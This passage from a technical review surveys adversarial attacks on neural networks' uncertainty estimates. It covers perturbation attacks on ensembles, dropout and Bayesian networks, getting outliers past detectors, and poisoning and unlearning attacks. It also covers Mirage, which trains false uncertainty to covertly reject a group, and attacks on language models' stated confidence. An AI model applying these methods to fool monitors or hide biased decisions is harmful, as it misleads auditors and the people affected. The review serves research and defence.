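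The difference was larger when the score was the variance across ten passes, a measure of epistemic uncertainty. At 0.005, the indirect attack raised MobileNetV2's AURC to 624.3 and the direct one to 453.2. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that softmax confidence gives the attacker more direct control over the distance to the decision boundary. Another reason follows from the variance formula, since a wrong prediction can have low variance wherever the passes agree, but high softmax confidence pushes them all to agree on the same label. This is probably also why the stabilising attack beat the minimum-variance attack on CIFAR-10. As with SelectiveNet, keeping the uncertainty score secret would give little protection.

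Dropout gave only slight protection. At a budget of 0.0005, MobileNetV2 had an AURC of 377.3 with plain softmax confidence and 343.2 with dropout and 30 passes, a reduction of 9%. For VGG16 the reduction was 8%. By comparison, an ensemble of five ResNet50s had a 42% lower AURC than a single ResNet50 at the same budget. On unattacked images, dropout's confidence ranking was slightly worse than plain softmax's for both MobileNetV2 and VGG16.

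### A mixed ensemble

An ensemble of networks with different architectures might resist these attacks better, since a perturbation fitted to one architecture transfers less well to another. Obadinma and colleagues averaged the outputs of a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100, then attacked this ensemble with underconfidence perturbations built on the transformer. The gradient-based version cut mean confidence from 0.920 to 0.637, but expected calibration error rose only from 0.028 to 0.048.

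The published averages suggest that ECE rose only slightly because the ensemble's accuracy fell along with its confidence, not because the ensemble resisted the attack. Calibration stayed fairly good while the predictions got much worse. The gap between accuracy and mean confidence can't exceed ECE, so accuracy must have been at least 0.89 before the attack and at most about 0.69 after it. Obadinma and colleagues had held the predicted label fixed for the transformer but not for the ensemble. The attack left the transformer nearly tied between classes, and the ResNet-50, also disturbed by the perturbation, probably changed the ensemble's prediction in many of those cases.

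The query-based version gave a similar but weaker result. It lowered mean confidence to 0.708 and raised ECE to 0.091, so accuracy was at most 0.80. Both results show that an attacker who can see only one member can substantially lower the ensemble's combined confidence, but they don't measure how well a mixed ensemble would withstand an attacker who checks the ensemble's own label.

### Do ensembles help?

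Ledda and colleagues found ensembles to be the least robust method, while Galil and El-Yaniv found them more resilient than a single network. Both findings can be right because the two groups studied different questions.

The two studies used different baselines. Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles mainly with dropout. They used variance across predictions, which a single network doesn't have, so their result can't show that an ensemble is worse than one network. Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with single networks, and the ensemble did better at every size and every budget.

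The goals and measures differ too. The stabilising attack is designed to make every prediction look certain, and the variance measures its success. ACE is designed to reverse the ranking, which can get much worse while the average uncertainty hardly changes. An ensemble could easily do badly on one test and fairly well on the other.

The budgets matter most. On a scale from 0 to 1, 8/255 is about 0.031, six times the largest white-box budget that Galil and El-Yaniv used on ensembles. Ledda and colleagues' attack also took 150 steps instead of one. The ensemble's advantage in ranking had already shrunk to a few per cent at 0.005, so there is no reason to expect much of it to survive a stronger attack at 0.031.

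Ledda and colleagues used five networks and suggest that more would help. The ImageNet results are consistent with this, since AURC under attack fell steadily as the ensemble grew from three networks to ten. But at the small budget, five networks already did clearly better than one, so ensemble size alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

The evidence conflicts on whether ensembles or dropout hold up better. Dropout left more variance at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, while ensembles protected the ranking much better at 0.0005 on ImageNet. One cause may be that an attacker facing an ensemble of five optimises against the same five networks that later make the prediction, whereas dropout draws new random versions each time. A perturbation fitted to some of those versions leaves a little disagreement among the others, which would keep the variance up without necessarily protecting the ranking. The ImageNet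 comparison also used different architectures for dropout and ensembles. Settling the question would require running an iterative, label-preserving ranking attack on both methods with the same architecture and training data.

On present evidence, an ensemble helps against very small perturbations and against attackers who must guess its design, but it does not defend against an attacker who has full access to the model and can make perturbations of ordinary size.

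### Better approximations to a Bayesian network

Ensembles and dropout both approximate a Bayesian network with less computation, so their failures might come from the approximation. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws sets of weights from the posterior, the distribution over weights that the training data and prior assumptions imply. HMC's samples are exact given enough time, but the method is practical only for networks with a few hundred thousand parameters.

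Earlier papers had reported that Bayesian networks were naturally robust. Feng and colleagues examined the code behind several of those claims and found errors in the attacks. In one case, correcting the errors reduced an HMC network's accuracy on MNIST under a 40-step PGD attack from the published 97.0% to 2.19%.

The code applied the softmax function twice, an easy mistake to make because Bayesian networks usually output probabilities and standard attack software expects logits. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23, so very different predictions give the attack similar values and the gradient becomes weak.

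The other error was to average the gradients of the networks' individual losses instead of taking the gradient of the loss on their average prediction. With the logarithmic loss, averaging the gradients weights each network by one over the probability it gives the true class. If one network gives the true class 0.9 and another gives it 0.01, nearly all the weight goes to the second network, which the attack has already fooled. Attacking the average prediction weights both networks equally.

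The same paper reports that Smith and Gal's (2018) well-known finding in favour of dropout uncertainty as a detector also no longer held once the errors were fixed. Epistemic uncertainty detected attacks no better than total uncertainty.

Feng and colleagues tested HMC, dropout and two kinds of variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. Their PGD+ attack doesn't need the true label. It uses 40 steps to change the predicted label and 40 more to lower the uncertainty, and all 80 stay within the same distance of the original image. They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain first, and averaged the accuracy over all rejection rates. An ideal detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that ranked the images in exactly the wrong order 12.5%.

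| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 60.2 | 41.3 | not tested |
| Dropout | 27.3 | 28.9 | 19.7 |
| Variational, over weights | 20.3 | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Variational, over functions | 17.5 | 24.2 | 20.1 |

Every score except HMC's on MNIST is below 50%, so the detectors mostly rejected clean images and kept attacked ones. HMC's 60.2% on MNIST is better than chance, although Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing. HMC also did best on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. These results suggest that a more faithful posterior preserves some information. The HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters, so it is unknown whether this would hold in a larger one.

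Plain PGD, which ignores uncertainty, did nearly as much damage. On CIFAR-10 with dropout, it brought the score down to 22.9%, while single-step FGSM left it at 77.0%. The example with three networks suggests why. FGSM's single step tends to leave an image near the boundary, where the sampled networks disagree, while PGD's forty steps carry it well into the wrong class, where they agree again. Detectors based on disagreement therefore looked effective when their designers tested them only on weak attacks.

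PGD+ changes labels, so these scores don't measure a label-preserving attack. But its second stage is effectively an overconfidence attack. That stage starts from an image that the first stage has already moved across the decision boundary, so it has less of the perturbation budget left than an attack that preserves the label.

### Steering the predictive distribution

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) gives a general method for attacking any model from which the attacker can sample predictions. A point attack moves one quantity, such as the mean prediction or the expected profit from a decision, towards a target. A distribution attack moves the whole predictive distribution towards a shape the attacker chooses.

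For the point attack, let $g(x,y)$ be the quantity of interest, $\mu(x')$ its average under the model's predictions for the altered input $x'$, and $G^*$ the target. The attacker solves

$$\min_{x'}\; \|\mu(x') - G^*\|^2$$

The gradient is a product of two averages:

$$2\,\big(\mu(x') - G^*\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{x'}\mu(x')$$

The attacker can rarely calculate either average exactly for a Bayesian network, and instead estimates both by sampling weights and outcomes. The two estimates must come from separate samples, because sharing samples would correlate their errors and make the product of the estimates wrong on average.

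The distribution attack minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a target distribution $\pi_A$ to the model's predictive distribution:

$$\min_{x'}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_A(y)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid x', \mathcal{D})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data. Its gradient contains a ratio of two averages over the weights, and a ratio of sample averages is biased however carefully the attacker draws the samples. Arce and colleagues remove the bias with a method called multi-level Monte Carlo. They write the exact ratio as a rough estimate plus an endless series of corrections, each based on twice as many samples as the one before. At every step the attacker computes a few corrections chosen at random and divides each by its chance of being chosen. The result is right on average, and the expected number of samples stays finite because the expensive corrections come up rarely.

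Neither form keeps the label fixed, but an attacker could preserve it by choosing a target in which the predicted class still has the largest probability, for example 0.4, with the rest spread over the other classes. The attacker would then need to check after the search that the label had not changed.

Arce and colleagues tested the method on a small Bayesian network for MNIST, with two hidden layers of ten neurons. They tried to raise the entropy of predictions on ordinary digits by steering them towards equal probabilities for all ten classes. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 was highly effective. Spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, that is a change of about 0.018 per pixel, or less than five of the 256 brightness levels. The distribution attack raised entropy more than the point attack did. The same method needs little modification to work on a deep ensemble if the attacker treats the ensemble's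 members as samples from a posterior.

Defences built for attacks that change predicted labels may not protect against attacks on confidence. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), an adversarially trained model had lower accuracy and a higher negative log-likelihood than an undefended model when both were under an attack on entropy, at every attack strength tested.

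The regression experiments of Arce and colleagues show when an attacker can't raise uncertainty. In a Bayesian linear regression with noise of known variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of a prediction is

$$x^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}x + \sigma^2$$

The matrix $\Lambda$ grows as data accumulate, so the epistemic term on the left shrinks, and the attacker can't change $\sigma^2$ by altering the input. With 1,000 training points and unrelated inputs, the attack failed to raise the variance. When the two inputs had a correlation of 0.98, it succeeded even with 1,000 points, because the data contained little information about points that broke this correlation. Classifiers don't have the same protection, because their aleatoric uncertainty depends on the input. Moving an image towards a decision boundary increases that uncertainty however much training data there was.

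Attackers with partial knowledge had mixed results. In one experiment, a winery reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency, whose Bayesian network predicts the wine's quality. The true measurements give a prediction of 1.4, and the winery wants 3. With a budget of 0.5, a winery that didn't know the network's architecture did about as well as one with full access. A winery that knew only the seven most informative of the eleven measurements missed the target by 0.43 on average, while one that knew only the seven least informative missed by 1.36, barely better than if it had reported the true measurements. With a third of the training data, the winery missed by 0.73. In a test on the linear regression, an attacker with different data and different prior assumptions could not raise the uncertainty at any budget.

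## Experiments with inputs unlike the training data

A network trained only on handwritten digits will still classify a picture of the letter B as a digit. Every label it can assign is wrong, so the user's only warning is a high uncertainty estimate, which an overconfidence attack suppresses.

An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution, or an outlier. An attacker using ACE needs the true label to know whether to raise or lower confidence, but with an outlier the attacker always wants to raise it, so they can reinforce the label the model already predicts.

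### Getting outliers past a threshold

Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into an attack that solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta), \hat{y}\big)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the label the model gives the outlier $x$ and $L$ is a classification loss such as cross-entropy. They chose the predicted label because its class is usually the closest one, so the input has the shortest distance to travel. The attack takes ten PGD steps with full access to the model, and works much like the stabilising attack that Ledda and colleagues published a year later.

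Zeng and colleagues attacked deep ensembles, DUQ, and two methods, DUE and SNGP, that place a Gaussian process on top of a network's learned features. They trained one set of models on MNIST digits and tested it on NotMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in various fonts. They trained another set on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Each model rejected inputs on which its confidence was below 0.9. The table gives the percentage of outliers that the models rejected.

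| Method | Letters, no attack | Letters, ε = 0.1 | Letters, ε = 0.3 | House numbers, no attack | House numbers, ε = 0.016 | House numbers, ε = 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 44 | 26 | 21 | 53 | 39 or 43 | 76 |
| DUQ | 98 | 78 | 40 | 100 | 72 | 4 |
| DUE | 69 | 1 | 0 | 95 | 81 | 82 |
| SNGP | 80 | 17 | 11 | 90 | 2 | 0 |

(The paper gives both 39 and 43 for the ensemble at 0.016.)

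SNGP rejected nine in ten house numbers before the attack, but accepted nearly all of them after changes of about four colour levels per pixel value. DUE seems fragile on letters but robust on house numbers. However, in one example it labelled a photograph of the digit 4 "airplane" with about 50% confidence, and an attack with a budget of 0.031 raised this to over 90%.

The ensemble rejected more house numbers under the largest attack than with no attack. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the best budget differs between datasets. A more likely cause is that they attacked ensembles with a single step, which can overshoot at larger budgets, as with ACE. DUE's rejection rate on house numbers also barely changed as the budget quadrupled, possibly because the attack got stuck, so neither result is good evidence of robustness.

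The rejection rates also don't account for how many inputs like the training data the same threshold rejects, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. DUQ produces distances, which were converted into probabilities for the experiment, so a threshold of 0.9 may be much stricter for DUQ than for an ensemble.

### Accuracy-rejection curves

A test that mixes familiar inputs with outliers avoids this problem. A researcher sorts all the inputs by uncertainty, rejects the most uncertain ones step by step, and plots the accuracy on the rest against the share rejected. This accuracy-rejection curve is like a risk-coverage curve, but it shows accuracy instead of the error rate and the share rejected instead of the share kept. The curve rises if the uncertainty estimate works.

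Ledda and colleagues used 600 images from CIFAR-10, on which they had trained their networks, and 900 from CIFAR-100. Suppose a network labels 95% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly and every label it gives a CIFAR-100 image counts as an error. It then gets 570 of 1,500 right, or 38%. What happens next depends on which images it rejects:

| Share rejected | Outliers first | Random order | Familiar images first |
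|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| 20% | 48% | 38% | 24% |
| 40% | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| 60% | 95% | 38% | 0% |

Without an attack, the ensembles and dropout networks that Ledda and colleagues tested had rising curves. When the researchers perturbed the outliers with increasing budgets, the curves fell until the models rejected familiar images before unfamiliar ones. The attack could do this without changing the familiar images. Networks assign some uncertainty to many ordinary photographs, so the attack only had to push the uncertainty of the outliers below that level.

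The minimum-variance attack damaged networks trained with dropout less than the stabilising attack did, which is partly why Ledda and colleagues rate dropout as the most robust method they tried.

DUQ's ranking worsened quickly under small perturbations, but its accuracy never dropped to zero. Ledda and colleagues suggest that outliers start too far from any class's centroid for the attack to bring them very close. Another explanation is that the attack's ten steps could change a pixel by at most 0.01, however large the budget. Zeng and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.063, and DUQ then rejected only 4% of the house numbers.

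### Models that predict a distribution over probabilities

Ensembles and dropout need several predictions to separate ignorance from noise. Dirichlet-based models attempt this with one. An ordinary classifier outputs a single set of class probabilities, whereas a Dirichlet-based model outputs a positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of probabilities is. The average probability of class $c$ is

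$$\bar{p}_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \alpha_c$$

With three classes, the values (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both give each class an average probability of one third. The first set of values makes all possible class probabilities equally plausible, which represents a lack of evidence. The second strongly favors probabilities close to one third for each class. The total $\alpha_0$ acts as a count of evidence and should be low for outliers.

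The usual uncertainty estimate for these models is the differential entropy, which measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is:

$$h = \sum_{c} \ln\Gamma(\alpha_c) - \ln\Gamma(\alpha_0) - \sum_{c} (\alpha_c - 1)\big(\Psi(\alpha_c) - \Psi(\alpha_0)\big)$$

$\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to all positive numbers, and $\Psi$ is the derivative of its logarithm. For (1, 1, 1), $h$ is −0.69, the highest value possible with three classes. For (100, 100, 100) it is −4.5.

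Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues tested four such models in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). PostNet estimates the density of the training data around an input. PriorNet trains on examples of outliers, DDNet learns to imitate an ensemble, and EvNet fits the Dirichlet distribution with a squared-error loss. These details come from Charpentier's later account in *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data* (2024).

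### Attacks on labels and attacks on uncertainty

The study distinguishes label attacks, which raise the cross-entropy loss to change the predicted class, from uncertainty attacks, which raise or lower the differential entropy. In both, an $\ell_2$ budget, called the radius, limits the size of the perturbation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by a little over two colour levels.

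For label attacks, the question was whether a model would treat an attacked image as unfamiliar. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which is 100 for a perfect detector. Its lower values depend on the share $\pi$ of the test inputs that belong to the class the detector is looking for. As fractions, they are

$$\text{random ranking} = \pi, \qquad \text{worst ranking} = 1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\ln(1-\pi)$$

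With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a random ranking scores 50 and the worst possible ranking scores 30.7. PostNet scored 66.9 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.2, but 32.9 at a radius of 1. At the larger radius, it therefore rated the attacked images as more familiar than the originals. In one example, altered pictures of a frog were classified as "deer" or "bird" with at least as much apparent evidence as the original.

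Charpentier also reports that label attacks ruined the models' ability to separate right predictions from wrong ones. PostNet's score fell from 98.7 to 7.8 at a radius of 0.5. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score falls as the attack makes right predictions rarer, even if the model ranks predictions no worse. A score as low as 7.8 is possible only if the measure treats right predictions as the class to find.

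Uncertainty attacks test the separation of familiar from unfamiliar inputs directly. Either the attacker makes CIFAR-10 images look like outliers while the house numbers stay unaltered, or the attacker makes the house numbers look familiar while the CIFAR-10 images stay unaltered. The AUC-PR scores were:

| Model | No attack | Familiar images attacked, radius 0.2 | Familiar images attacked, radius 0.5 | Outliers attacked, radius 0.2 | Outliers attacked, radius 0.5 |
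|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 81.8 | 47.2 | 22.4 | 40.7 | 23.3 |
| PriorNet | 54.4 | 30.0 | 17.9 | 30.7 | 19.5 |
| DDNet | 82.8 | 59.2 | 28.9 | 57.2 | 20.8 |
| EvNet | 80.3 | 45.4 | 21.7 | 46.5 | 34.6 |

At larger radii, the scores of PriorNet and DDNet stopped falling at 15.4, presumably because their rankings were completely reversed. If so, by the formula above, a random ranking of the same images would score about 28. Most of the models were therefore worse than random at a radius of 0.5, whichever group the attacker altered. Training on outliers did not protect PriorNet, though its outliers were CIFAR-100 images rather than house numbers.

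### From a reversed ranking to a random one

Kopetzki and colleagues tried two remedies. In adversarial training, they added attacked images to the training data. In median smoothing, they made many noisy copies of an input, computed the uncertainty for each copy and used the median, so that a few extreme values would have little influence. In the published paper, they conclude that adversarial training had a minor effect and that smoothing significantly increased robustness.

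In a first version of the study, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) showed one way adversarial training can fail. They measured how often a model correctly classified images as familiar or unfamiliar, with a guarantee that small changes could not alter the result. With ordinary training, DDNet at a noise level of 0.2 did this for 88.7% of familiar images and 8.7% of unfamiliar ones. With training against uncertainty attacks, the figures were 4.4% and 100%. The model now rejected nearly all images instead of accepting nearly all of them, so it was no better at telling the two groups apart.

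The case for smoothing is also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. When the attacker altered the outliers with a radius of 0.5 or more, the smoothed models scored between 44.5 and 62.4, compared with the 20s and 30s in the table. However, the smoothed models were tested on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, where a random ranking scores 50, while in the test without smoothing it scores 28. Smoothing had turned a reversed ranking into a roughly random one. Against a very small attack, it may have done harm. At a radius of 0.1, DDNet scored 72.0 without smoothing, far above the random score, and 46.2 with it, slightly below the random score.

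Smoothing also gives guaranteed limits on the score, but for PostNet at a radius of 0.1 these were wide, running from 35.1 to 97.3 in a test where the lowest possible score is 30.7. Charpentier acknowledges that under strong attacks, detection with smoothing is about as good as guessing. Looking back on the work, he describes the gains from both remedies as small and the problem as unsolved.

A newer defence had a similar outcome at larger budgets. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, combine median smoothing with a bonus for inputs whose score is stable under noise, given only if the median score is already high enough to look familiar. They tested it on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using softmax confidence as the basic score and averaging over six sets of outliers. When the attacker raised confidence in the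 outliers with a budget of 8/255, the defence increased AUROC from 3.8% to 52.7%, which is close to chance. At 2/255, it increased AUROC from 57.8% to 77.7%, so the score could still help detect outliers. These attacks followed the gradient of the basic score, and an attacker who targeted the smoothed score might do better.

### Raising doubt or removing it

An attacker can make familiar inputs look like outliers or make outliers look familiar, and the studies differ on which is easier. Arce and colleagues tried both on their small Bayesian network, with MNIST digits as the familiar inputs and NotMNIST letters as the outliers. Without an attack, the digits mostly had low entropy and the letters high entropy. Raising the entropy of the digits with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 made the network nearly useless for detecting letters. Lowering the entropy of the letters was harder, but the same budget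 still almost closed the entropy gap between letters and digits.

Another experiment used equal numbers of digits and letters and measured the network's accuracy on the share of inputs for which its predictions had the lowest entropy. Before the attack, that share was mainly digits and accuracy was high. The attack sharply reduced accuracy, whatever the size of the share.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Stoica and colleagues, raising confidence in outliers did more damage than lowering confidence in familiar images. At 8/255, the first attack left an AUROC of 3.8% and the second left 27.9%. This is compatible with the finding of Arce and colleagues, who describe how far entropy moved, while Stoica and colleagues measure how images rank by confidence. An underconfidence attack on a familiar image often ends in a near tie between two classes, with a confidence around 0.5, and an outlier that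 was already below 0.5 would still rank as less familiar. An overconfidence attack, by contrast, can push outliers above all but the most confident familiar images.

### Where the outliers come from

All of these image experiments take their outliers from another benchmark dataset. Stoica and colleagues follow a common division into near outliers, which show different things from the training images in a similar style, and far outliers, which also differ in style. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, images from CIFAR-100 are near outliers and images of house numbers are far outliers. Far outliers are usually easier to detect, partly because two datasets can differ in framing, colour and background as well as in what they show. The results on house numbers are therefore weak evidence of how a medical classifier would handle a rare disease on an otherwise ordinary scan. An attacker might need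 to alter such a scan less to make it pass as familiar, because it would already be closer to the training data.

The tests also assume that the attacker knows which inputs are outliers. This is reasonable for someone who submits a single picture, but not for someone who tampers with a camera feed and can't inspect every frame. That attacker could instead raise confidence in every frame. Outliers would still pass a fixed threshold, so the results of Zeng et al. would hold. The ranking results might not, because Ledda et al. and Kopetzki et al. did not alter the familiar images when they attacked the outliers. If confidence in the familiar images rose too, some of the original order could survive, and an operator who reviewed the least certain tenth of each day's frames might still catch outliers that a fixed threshold would let through.

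## Attacks through training, and attacks on language models

An attacker who tampers with a camera feed has to alter every picture they want the model to wrongly accept. If they can influence the model's training instead, they don't need to alter those pictures, because the model itself will give them the wrong confidence.

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning a model means planting harmful examples in its training data. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023) used poisoning to attack outliers in *Manipulating Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning*, having attacked them at test time a year earlier. The attacker picks one outlier that the model would normally reject for low confidence. Training on the poisoned examples creates a false region of high confidence around it, so the model later accepts the unaltered outlier.

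The poisoned examples keep their correct labels, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. The model also performs as well as before on other inputs. The attack succeeded against leading uncertainty methods on image benchmarks and on a detector of COVID-19 misinformation. Its main limitation is that the attacker must choose the target before training, whereas a test-time attacker can choose any input after training.

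Poisoning can also corrupt conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible labels instead of one. The set should contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, and a large set indicates uncertainty. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that manipulate these sets while keeping the predicted labels correct. It gives the example of a doctor who uses the sets to decide which predictions need a closer look.

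### Malicious requests for deletion

Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people demand that a company delete their data. Machine unlearning removes the influence of deleted records from a model without retraining it from scratch. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that exploits unlearning. The attacker controls part of the training data and chooses which records to have deleted.

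To lower confidence in a target input, the attacker minimises the predicted class's lead over the runner-up, the same loss that Obadinma and colleagues used on images. A second term makes the target's probabilities resemble those of typical inputs with the same label, so that the low confidence looks natural. Testing every possible set of deletions would take far too long. Qian and colleagues instead look for the set $w$ whose removal changes the model's weights $\theta$ in the most useful direction:

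$$\max_{w}\; \frac{\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta)^{\top}\,\Psi(w)}{\|\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta)\|\;\|\Psi(w)\|}$$

Here $\ell$ is the attacker's loss and $\Psi(w)$ is the step that unlearning subtracts from the weights. The fraction is 1 when that step points exactly along the gradient, which reduces the loss fastest.

The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) before and after an attack that combined overconfidence and underconfidence. Isotonic regression is a recalibration method that fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy.

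| Method | CIFAR-10 before | CIFAR-10 after | CIFAR-100 before | CIFAR-100 after | ImageNet-100 before | ImageNet-100 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.100 | 0.338 | 0.204 | 0.431 | 0.139 | 0.353 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.115 | 0.287 | 0.204 | 0.391 | 0.153 | 0.255 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.117 | 0.313 | 0.199 | 0.363 | 0.229 | 0.291 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.138 | 0.242 | 0.215 | 0.293 | 0.157 | 0.347 |
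| Isotonic regression | 0.096 | 0.206 | 0.209 | 0.282 | 0.157 | 0.190 |

Deleting random records barely changed most of these figures. The ensemble ended with a lower error than the single network on all three datasets, but it was still badly calibrated. The attack also worked when the attacker chose which records to delete using a model with a different architecture.

The experiment may overstate the threat for two reasons. First, the attacker could choose among the training records most similar to each target, and few real data providers would own those records. Second, the underconfidence loss doesn't penalise a changed label, since it reaches zero when the runner-up class ties with the original prediction and stays at zero if the runner-up becomes the new prediction. When Qian and colleagues compared their attack with older deletion attacks, they measured the damage only on inputs whose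 labels had not changed.

### False uncertainty from the model's owner

A model's owner has the most control over its training. *Confidential Guardian* describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender trains its model to report low confidence for these applicants, who then end up in a slow review process that looks like ordinary caution.

The training method, called Mirage, starts from a well-calibrated model and trains it further with two losses. Inputs outside the chosen group get the usual cross-entropy loss. For inputs inside it, the model learns to match a nearly uniform distribution that slightly favours the true class $y$:

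$$t(k) = \begin{cases} \beta + \dfrac{1-\beta}{K} & \text{if } k = y \\[2mm] \dfrac{1-\beta}{K} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $K = 20$ classes and $\beta = 0.15$, the true class gets a probability of 0.19 and every other class gets 0.04. The label is still right, but a system that rejects uncertain predictions will reject this one.

| Task | Group made uncertain | Share of data | Overall accuracy, before and after | Accuracy in the group, before and after | Calibration error in the affected bin |
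|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images in 20 broad classes | Willow trees | 1.0% | 83.98%, 83.92% | 91.98%, 92.15% | 0.585 |
| Age from face photographs | White men | 22.9% | 56.91%, 56.98% | 61.68%, 61.75% | 0.329 |
| Loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores who want home-improvement loans | 2.2% | 91.71%, 91.78% | 93.61%, 93.73% | 0.114 |
| Income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.02%, 84.93% | 76.32%, 76.25% | 0.092 |

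Accuracy hardly changed, even within the targeted groups, but the calibration error in the affected bin reveals the manipulation, most clearly for the willows. The willows stand out because, with 20 classes, few unmanipulated predictions have a confidence near 0.19. With two classes, many unmanipulated predictions have a confidence of 0.55 or 0.6, which dilutes the calibration error.

The same kind of training could also protect privacy. An owner could make a model uncertain about people who don't want it to make confident predictions about them, while keeping it accurate for everyone else. A calibration audit would flag this use too, so the auditor would have to know about it in advance.

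### Checking calibration without seeing the model

A lender may refuse to show an auditor its model, and the auditor can't simply trust the confidence scores that the lender reports. *Confidential Guardian* proposes a check based on a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a hidden piece of information has some property without revealing anything else about it. The check has four steps:

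1. The owner commits to a model cryptographically, which prevents a later swap.
2. For each input in a reference dataset, the owner proves that the stated probabilities came from that model.
3. The proof sorts the predictions into confidence bins and keeps hidden totals of confidence and correct answers for each bin.
4. The owner proves that the gap between accuracy and confidence in every bin is below a public threshold. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

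Without the last two steps, proving that the model ran correctly would not be enough, because a network can be built to give false uncertainty. *Confidential Guardian* proves that an owner can add neurons that recognise a chosen region of inputs and shift the logits there, while leaving all other outputs unchanged.

Checking each bin also matters when an attack affects only a small group of inputs. Changing the confidence of 1% of the inputs can raise the overall ECE by at most 0.02, because each input can add at most $1/n$ to the error of the bin it leaves and $1/n$ to that of the bin it joins. The reported ECE for the willow experiment rose much more, from 0.066 to 0.182. Either the extra training also changed the confidence on other images, or the measurement used a different mix of images.

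The proof needs more time and communication for larger models. It takes 0.42 seconds per applicant for the loan model, but an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per photograph for the age model. Checking 1,000 photographs one after another would take nearly four days.

The check works only if the reference data include enough of the targeted group, so an auditor who doesn't suspect that group could easily miss the manipulation. A larger $\beta$ also makes Mirage harder to detect, though the model then rejects the group less reliably. A failed check doesn't prove dishonesty, because models can be badly calibrated by accident.

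### Training shared between participants

In federated learning, participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server. A participant could train with a loss like Mirage's and send updates that distort confidence but not accuracy. Poor calibration is common in this setting, which would make such an attack somewhat harder to notice. *Unlocking the Potential of Model Calibration in Federated Learning* (2024) found that federated training produced worse calibration than centralised training even without an attacker.

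Confidence can also help the server find malicious participants. *Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense* (2024) uses confidence scores to detect harmful updates, and reports better accuracy and stability when 25%, 50% or 75% of participants are malicious. This is good evidence that the defense works against attacks on accuracy, but weaker evidence that it works against a participant who manipulates confidence itself, since that participant could try to make the monitored scores look normal.

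### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. There are three common ways to get a confidence score from it:

- The probabilities the model gives to the tokens in its answer work like the softmax confidence of an image classifier, but many commercial services don't reveal them.
- The user can ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) counts a question as uncertain if agreement is 0.7 or lower.
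- The user can ask the model to state a number, such as "80%", along with its answer.

These scores can differ widely for the same answer. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, compared two of them for Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The model's stated confidence averaged 43%, while its token probabilities implied 92%. An attack that replaced words with synonyms lowered the average stated confidence to 27%, while the confidence implied by token probabilities barely changed, at 94%. On two other sets of questions the averages were closer, but the correlation between the scores was mostly weak.

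Token probabilities can also be misleading without any attack. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, switch off some of a model's attention heads, the parts that carry information between words, and measure how much the versions disagree. Acting on this signal roughly halved the errors that got through a filter based on confidence. The signal worked well when the model took its answer from a supplied text, but less well when the model answered from memory. The method resembles Monte Carlo dropout, so an attacker might defeat it the same way, by making the versions agree.

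When confidence is measured by agreement between repeated answers, an attacker could also lower it a lot without changing the most common answer. If nine of ten replies agree, for example, an attacker could reduce that to four and scatter the other six among different answers, lowering agreement from 0.9 to 0.4.

### A backdoor that raises doubt

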